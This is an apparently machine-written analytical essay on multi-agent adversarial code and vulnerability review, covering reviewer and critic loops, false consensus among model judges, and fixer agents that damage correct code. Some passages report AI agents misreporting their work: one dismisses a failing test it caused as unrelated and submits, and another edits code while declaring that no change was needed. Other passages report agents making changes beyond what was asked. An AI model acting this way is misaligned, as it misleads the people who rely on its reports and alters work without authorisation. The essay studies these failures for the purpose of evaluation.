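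One case can't give a rate, but testing a sample of the rejected candidates could have. If Agarwal had tested 30 of the roughly 135 and found no real flaws, the share of real flaws among all the rejected candidates would probably have been below 10%. Even then, the reviewers might have rejected up to 13 real flaws, compared with about 36 candidates that survived. His campaign on the Chrome browser, which used more than 80 agents and produced no CVEs, is hard to interpret because the candidates may all have been false or the reviewers may have rejected some real ones.

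Some real flaws will probably be lost, because any one opponent in stage A can eliminate a candidate. Suppose the three opponents in stage B and the critic in stage D could do the same. If each of the six reviewers in these stages wrongly refuted one real flaw in twenty, independently of the others, about a quarter of the real flaws would be discarded. The proof graders had the reverse problem, since accepting a single objection from any of twelve prompts would have meant rejecting most sound proofs.

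### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL used more than 80 agents. They reported a padding oracle in the module for CMS, a standard format for encrypted and signed messages. A padding oracle is a flaw in which a program's responses reveal whether an altered message decrypts to correctly formatted data. An attacker who can observe these responses many times may be able to recover secret information. The agents rated the supposed flaw as medium severity, 5.9 out of 10.

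Ten agents assigned to the finding, including a senior one acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed it. (The paper's introduction says more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, some of them dedicated adversarial reviewers, but the detailed account gives that number as the size of the whole campaign.) An agent that had not seen the discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the responses did not differ in the way the attack required.

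All the reviewers wrongly assumed that correct formatting meant the program had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message can also produce correct formatting by chance. It then yields a wrong key, and a later integrity check fails just as it does for a badly formatted message. A skeptic who accepts the assumption can attack every other step of the argument without finding the error. The test ran the code, so it did not depend on any assumption about how the code behaved.

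Agarwal made the test mandatory after this failure, so the failure is evidence about skeptical reading alone, not the finished method. He attributes the failure partly to a habit carried over from reviewing standards, where agents can only reason about the text. But tests can also be wrong, and in the wolfSSL campaign one test wrongly confirmed a flaw because it detected a pattern that the test program itself had produced.

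### What ten agreeing skeptics are worth

If ten independent reviewers each had a 30% chance of endorsing the false flaw, all ten would do so about six times in a million. The unanimous verdict therefore suggests that the actual reviewers were not independent, and that the tenth endorsement added little evidence beyond the first.

Two studies measured this in ordinary model judges that were not told to be skeptical. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and the shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles. Skeptics of security findings may differ from these judges, but the results suggest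 that an outside critic reduces shared errors without removing them.

The outside critic did help in Agarwal's campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems. It found mistakes in three of 19 proposed fixes that Claude reviewers had approved, and three bugs that they had missed. Withholding context may also have helped. In the wolfSSL campaign, three agents made the same mistake about byte order in a specification, and an agent without their context corrected it.

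Agarwal's cases justify the rule that a team should not accept unanimity in place of a test it could run. His broader conclusion, that unanimity should not by itself raise confidence in a finding, goes too far, since even 3.5 independent votes are evidence and he doesn't report how often unanimous reviewers were right.

### Two stages in sequence

The harsh reviewer in the first section's example objected to 80 of 100 defective changes and 225 of 900 sound ones. Suppose a second reviewer tries to refute all 305 objections, and 85% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones survive. The author then receives 68 correct objections and 45 false ones, a precision of 60%.

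This beats the neutral reviewer, who found 60 defects and raised 90 false objections. In general, the two stages find more defects than the neutral reviewer if more than 75% of the correct objections survive the second review, and raise fewer false objections if less than 40% of the false ones do. When both conditions hold, the two stages are better however missed defects are weighted against false objections, leaving aside the expense of the second review.

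A higher evidence threshold alone could not produce this result. If the neutral reviewer were strict enough to fault only 45 sound changes, it would find about 45 defects, not 68. The combined d′ is 2.11, against 1.53 for the neutral reviewer, because the second stage examines each claim afresh and makes its own mistakes.

Now suppose that 100 of the 225 false objections rest on a premise the second reviewer shares, and that 95% of these survive. The other 125 still survive at a rate of 20%.

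| Process | Real defects reported | False objections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer alone | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Harsh reviewer alone | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| Harsh reviewer, then refuter | 68 | 45 | 60% |
| The same, with a shared premise | 68 | 120 | 36% |
| Shared premise, then a second, similar refuter | 58 | 95 | 38% |
| Shared premise, one refuter, then a test | 61 | 6 | 91% |

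With the shared premise, precision falls below the neutral reviewer's. A second refuter of the same kind removes few of the remaining false objections and rejects additional real defects, leaving fewer real defects than the neutral reviewer found. The last row assumes that 90% of real defects and 5% of false objections pass a test, regardless of the premise behind them.

The wide search in the first stage is useful only because the filter removes most of the extra false objections. If the neutral reviewer's objections went through the same refuter without a shared premise, 51 real defects and 18 false objections would remain. The harsh first stage adds 17 real defects and 27 false objections, or 1.6 false objections for each extra defect. Without the filter, it added nearly seven for each extra defect.

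### Filters tested against known answers

The survival rates in this example are assumptions, but some researchers have measured such rates on code with known flaws. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had agents check alerts from static-analysis tools on small Java test programs. The tools had flagged over 92% of the safe programs, and the best agent cut this to 6.3%, so about 7% of the false alerts survived. The filtering also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, so 78% survived. At these rates, the example would end with 62 real defects and about 15 false objections.

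That study gave the agent a neutral instruction to "verify if this static analysis finding represents a real vulnerability or an FP" (a false positive). On a set of newer C and C++ alerts, an agent that could explore the code identified 95.5% of the false positives, compared with 36.4% for ordinary prompting. Xiong and Zhang attribute the gain mainly to reading across files and working in several turns, so a second review that reads more of the code can filter out false positives well without adversarial framing. The alerts also came from rule-based tools, whose mistakes a language model is less likely to share than another language model's.

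When both stages are language models, the filter may remove much less. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an adversarial verifier from a different model family reduced the false positives on 130 safe samples from 119 to 78 without removing any real flaws. At those rates, the example would keep all 80 real defects but also about 147 false objections, more than the neutral reviewer raised.

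In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) fixed his hypotheses and tests in advance, then ran a security-testing agent on a deliberately vulnerable practice website 10 times with its verification stage and 10 times without. Median precision was 0.471 with the stage and 0.353 without it. In a follow-up study, the stage kept 93.8% of the real findings, but the lower confidence limit was 87.5%, below the 90% he had required. A model from the same family as the agent graded the findings and may have shared some of its mistakes, and a human check was still pending.

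*ABSENTIA* (2026), a system that looks for missing access checks in web applications, shows why a person should check a model grader's verdicts. Its falsification stage removed a third of the reports, and precision rose from 40.5% to 50.8% according to a model grader. A person also judged 73 of the findings without knowing the grader's verdicts. On those findings, the difference in precision with and without the stage was seven points by the grader's verdicts but only one point by the person's.

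Testing findings after the refutation stage removes the need for a grader, but it leaves a gap similar to the one in Agarwal's pipeline. In *OpenAnt* (2026), adversarial verification kept 190 of 376 suspected vulnerabilities, and automated tests reproduced 144 of these. Precision among the survivors was at least 76%, and may have been higher because some flaws, such as timing-dependent ones, are hard to reproduce automatically. The 186 rejected findings were not tested, so the result doesn't show how many of them were real.

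### Bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The result of a refutation also depends on which claim the skeptic attacks. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong, since its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

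Of the 45 reports, 5 (11%) described vulnerabilities and 41 (91%) described real defects. Some of the difference arose because the maintainers had recently raised their requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. A reviewer told to refute the claim "this is a vulnerability" should have rejected 40 of the reports, including 36 that described real defects, while a reviewer told to refute the claim "this is a defect" should have rejected only four.

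The refuters in Agarwal's setup argue that nobody can reach the faulty code or that the conditions for an attack are unrealistic. These arguments help a maintainer decide whether to publish a security warning, but the discarded findings may include bugs worth fixing. Stenberg says that users had never run into many of the bugs in the November batch, so a maintainer short of time might reasonably leave some of them for later. A refuter that could return "a bug, but not a vulnerability" would keep such bugs available without presenting them as urgent.

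## A reviewer, a critic and an author agent in one loop

Agarwal's refuters could remove other reviewers' objections but not add any. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a critic that works between a reviewer and an author agent and can both remove and add objections. The author agent then edits the work to answer the remaining objections, so a false one may lead it to break working code.

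### How the loop works

All three roles ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The author agent writes code or a plan, and the reviewer writes a review that ends in approval or a request for changes. The critic reads the same material and the review, then agrees with the review or disputes it. If the critic disputes the review, the reviewer revises it, and the exchange continues for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged. Once the reviewer and critic settle on one review, the author agent edits the code and the process starts again on the new version. The loop stops when the reviewer's first review of a version finds no flaws and the critic agrees at once.

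Neither prompt is hostile, despite the protocol's name. The reviewer is told to "Review the code for correctness" and ignore style. For changes to existing projects, its prompt adds "If the diff looks correct, say so." The critic has to answer two questions, "Is every issue the reviewer flagged actually a real bug?" and "Did the reviewer miss any real bugs?" An honest answer may therefore shorten or lengthen the list of objections, and the questions don't push the critic toward objecting or approving.

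The stopping rule favors more editing. If the critic persuades the reviewer to drop a false objection, the two still did not agree at once, so the author agent gets another turn to edit the code even though nobody has found a flaw in it.

### Programming problems

Qiu and Gill first tested the protocol on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks with hidden tests. Fifty-seven of the problems are rated hard in the benchmark.

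| Method | Who checks the program | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nobody | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-Refine | The author agent, which then edits once | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Single reviewer | One reviewer, followed by one edit | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two reviewers | Two independent reviewers, followed by one edit | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | Three independent reviewers and a fourth who weighs their reviews, for up to two rounds | 82% | 39 of 57 |
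| Adversarial Review | A reviewer and a critic, with repeated edits | 87% | 43 of 57 |

The paper's prose also gives MARS 85% and 43 hard problems, but the five-point lead that it reports for Adversarial Review matches the table.

The conditions with one and two reviewers used the same reviewer prompt as Adversarial Review, so they help separate the critic's contribution from the effect of a second opinion. Adding a second independent reviewer brought no improvement, while using a critic instead was associated with about 12 more solved problems. This suggests that checking the objections was more useful than collecting more of them.

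However, the single- and two-reviewer methods allowed only one edit, whereas Adversarial Review re-examined each new version. MARS, which allowed a second round but no exchange between reviewers, achieved about half of the gain. Qiu and Gill did not test a single reviewer with as many rounds as Adversarial Review, which would have shown how much the critic added. Adversarial Review's lead over MARS is about five problems, which could be chance. The pass rates measure only the finished programs, not how many objections were right.

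### False consensus

To test the reviews themselves, Qiu and Gill used 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) from *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark built from real projects. A judge model compared the reviewer's comments with those of human reviewers. This test involved no editing, so the number of edits cannot explain any difference between the methods.

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

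$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The single reviewer scored 0.495, the two reviewers 0.503 and MARS 0.501. Adversarial Review came last with 0.457. Here the critic seems to have made the reviews worse.

Qiu and Gill examined two of the failures. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added another speculative bug. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill confirmed was real. The reviewer replied with an argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in. The final review left out the bug, which MARS had caught.

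They call this false consensus, meaning that the two agents agreed without enough evidence. It produced false objections in one case and a missed defect in the other. Such agreement can look like independent confirmation, as with the unanimous verdict on the supposed OpenSSL flaw.

The revised protocol kept the same agents but gave the critic three verdicts instead of two. The critic can agree, dispute an objection by citing code that contradicts it, or say that an objection is plausible but lacks support. After the third verdict, the reviewer must find code that either confirms or refutes the objection, and drop the objection if the code refutes it. The new prompt also forbids the reviewer to approve the change merely because the critic called a concern speculative.

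With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five scores. Qiu and Gill do not report recall and false objections separately, so the effect on each is unknown. For example, a method with 40% precision and 53% recall has an F1 of about 0.457. It could reach 0.533 by raising precision to 53%, which would mean fewer false objections, or by raising recall to 80%, which would mean finding more defects.

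The rules could help with both problems, because they let the critic challenge tentative concerns and make it harder for the reviewer to dismiss a real one. But they are stricter on the reviewer's objections than on the critic's. The reviewer must include any missed bug the critic names, even if the critic cites no evidence, so a speculative addition like the one in the first failure could still get through.

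The improvement is also uncertain. Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same benchmark they then used to test the rules, and they did not revise the other methods' prompts in the same way. They give no margins of error for the scores.

Kumar's benchmark makes false objections hard to measure. It includes only pull requests that drew at least two substantive human comments, so it has no clean pull requests to serve as controls. A correct comment that no human reviewer made may also count as a mistake. Scores from the two papers are probably not comparable, because an F1 of 0.533 requires a recall of at least 36%, and the best of Kumar's eight models found 31% of the issues that people had raised.

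### Repairs in real projects

The third test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent must find the fault and write a patch that passes hidden tests. Claude Code followed written instructions for each method. It solved 71.6% of the issues without review, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with the original two-verdict version of Adversarial Review.

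The gain over working without review is 18 issues. An unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.2, though comparing the methods issue by issue might be more sensitive. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also had the agent write a plan and get it reviewed before coding, which neither of the other methods did, so some of the gain may come from planning.

The critic did help with a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart's axis erased settings for its labels. The agent without review and the agent with MARS both tried to restore the settings afterwards, and their patches failed. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic corrected it, and the agent changed the reset instead. Its patch was shorter than the other two and passed.

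The exchange led to a worse patch for an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, which asked for an option to write extra header rows in a table. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the table-reading function separately, and the critic did not reject the question as outside the issue. The author agent then removed an existing setting and added a new reading method. This patch failed, while the smaller one written without review passed. Qiu and Gill blame the reviewer's speculative concern, but the question may have been fair and the author agent may have handled it badly.

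### Wording and structure

Every method used a neutral reviewer, so none of these conditions isolates the effect of adversarial wording. The methods differ in how many agents review, whether they answer each other, and how often the author agent edits.

The change from two verdicts to three comes closest to testing the effect of wording, because it altered only the prompts. But the new prompts specified what evidence the agents needed to settle a disagreement, not how severe to be. The instructions for SWE-bench Verified include the line "Adversarial validation catches what consensus misses", but they came with the whole workflow, so we can't tell whether that line had any effect.

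### Review of code that already works

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) measures how edits made after review affect correct code. In Imbue's pipeline, one agent writes a fix, a reviewer comments on it, and a fixer agent edits the code in response. The average score across all tasks did not change significantly.

In a controlled experiment published in April 2026, Imbue tested its own open-source reviewer, *Vet*, on 15 tasks where the first agent's code already passed all the tests, so scores could fall but not rise. *Vet* objected to the code in eight tasks, and one of those scored worse after the fixers responded. With so few cases, the true rate of harm after an objection could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%.

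Few of the objections described a defect that didn't exist. Six were requests for more tests, and Imbue describes the other two as real issues or possible edge cases. Imbue attributes the harm to what it calls overreach, in which the fixer makes changes beyond those requested in the review.

In the post's opening example, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser converts color percentages, and the review asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. Claude Sonnet, as the fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, but Sonnet called the failure unrelated to its changes and submitted the code. A perfectly accurate reviewer could have written the same comment, so better reviewing alone would not have prevented the error.

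Review helped when something was wrong with the code. One patch to the automation tool Ansible passed 22 of 23 tests. After the reviewer identified two issues, the fixer reached 23 of 23 with either model and with long or short comments. In another task, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its setup every time someone asked for its version, and the fixer corrected this with one line. The tests did not cover that fault, so the score stayed the same. Review can therefore lead to repairs of defects that the author agent missed, but Imbue gives no count of these repairs to compare with the number of regressions.

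More detailed reviews led Sonnet, the weaker fixer, to change more code. On average, it changed 46 lines after full comments and 19 after summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. In one task, when Sonnet saw only the summary, it fixed a memory leak and two minor faults by changing four lines. When it saw the full explanation, it rewrote 113 lines, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 to 8 out of 17.

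Imbue isolated one change of wording, in the fixer's instructions. The original prompt told it to fix the issues in the review, while softer versions told it to fix them only when confident or to skip anything it could not fix safely. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, but they made little difference to Opus. So a demanding instruction to the fixer can do harm even when the review is accurate.

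### False rejections in larger numbers

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested explicitly false objections on a larger scale. They gave coding agents 20 consecutive requests on the same project and checked each submission with hidden tests. In one experiment, a supervisor told the agents about every real failure but also rejected some correct submissions at random, saying only that verification had failed.

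GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra received over 4,400 of these false rejections. They resubmitted the code unchanged in only 1.4% and 0.7% of cases, respectively, but their edits broke it in only 1.4% and 1.7%. The risk was higher when the agent had to respond in a new conversation, with no memory of writing the code. Across five models, 3.5% to 11.4% of these repair rounds broke a passing test. Imbue's fixers also started without the first agent's conversation.

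These rates allow a rough estimate of whether a harsh reviewer helps in such a loop. In the first section's example, the harsh prompt raised 6.75 false objections for each extra defect it found. If breaking sound code is as bad as leaving a defect unrepaired, that prompt helps only when the agent is at least 6.75 times as likely to repair a reported defect as to break sound code in response to a false objection.

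GPT-5.6 passed this test easily when it kept its conversation, repairing 30% of real failures and breaking 1.4% of correct submissions. In a new conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of real failures and broke a test in 4.5% to 9.5% of the false alarms, a ratio of only two to four, so the extra objections would do more harm than good. A reviewer usually says more than "verification failed", which could improve the ratio. Naming the failing tests raised Opus 5.5's repair rate to 45%, but also raised the share of repair rounds that broke another test from 7% to 12%.

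False rejections also waste effort. When the supervisor rejected half of the correct submissions, the two models spent about a third of their calls on needless repairs. Their project completion rates were 13 and 11 percentage points lower than with a supervisor that made no mistakes, which erased most of the benefit of having a supervisor.

This supervisor never missed a failure, so a real reviewer would probably do worse. In the same study, ten models judged matched pairs of correct and incorrect code, and the strictest rejected 41% to 58% of the correct versions. No model's rejection rate for incorrect code was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for correct code.

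### Why agents rarely leave the code alone

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), a study of coding agents, included five pull requests without defects. After reading comments from GitHub Copilot's review tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Some of these edits may have been responses to reasonable suggestions about quality rather than to false objections.

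Agents that received no comments, only an instruction to review the change and fix any problems, also edited the code. Sonnet did so in all 25 runs and Haiku in 16. Claude Fable 5.1 edited the code in 20 runs and removed the new feature altogether in the other five. Wynter suggests that the agents took the instruction as a sign that problems existed, which would make it a mild form of adversarial framing.

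When a commercial checker reported no problems, the agents changed nothing in any of 75 runs. These agents had instructions only to fix the checker's findings, so this does not show that the checker's report stopped them. Wynter's company develops the checker.

An agent may edit code even when it declares that no change is needed. On one set of tasks in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of repeated requests to restructure code, Claude Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns in which it declared that no change was needed.

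An objection can also do damage when the code is defective but the objection names the wrong fault. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models buggy Python programs with a confident diagnosis that pointed to the wrong place. When asked only to judge the diagnosis, the models usually recognized that it was wrong. When asked to repair the program, they tended to follow it anyway, and the three open models solved fewer problems than they did with no diagnosis. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents that think at length before editing. It still suggests that judging each objection in a separate step before editing could prevent some harmful edits.
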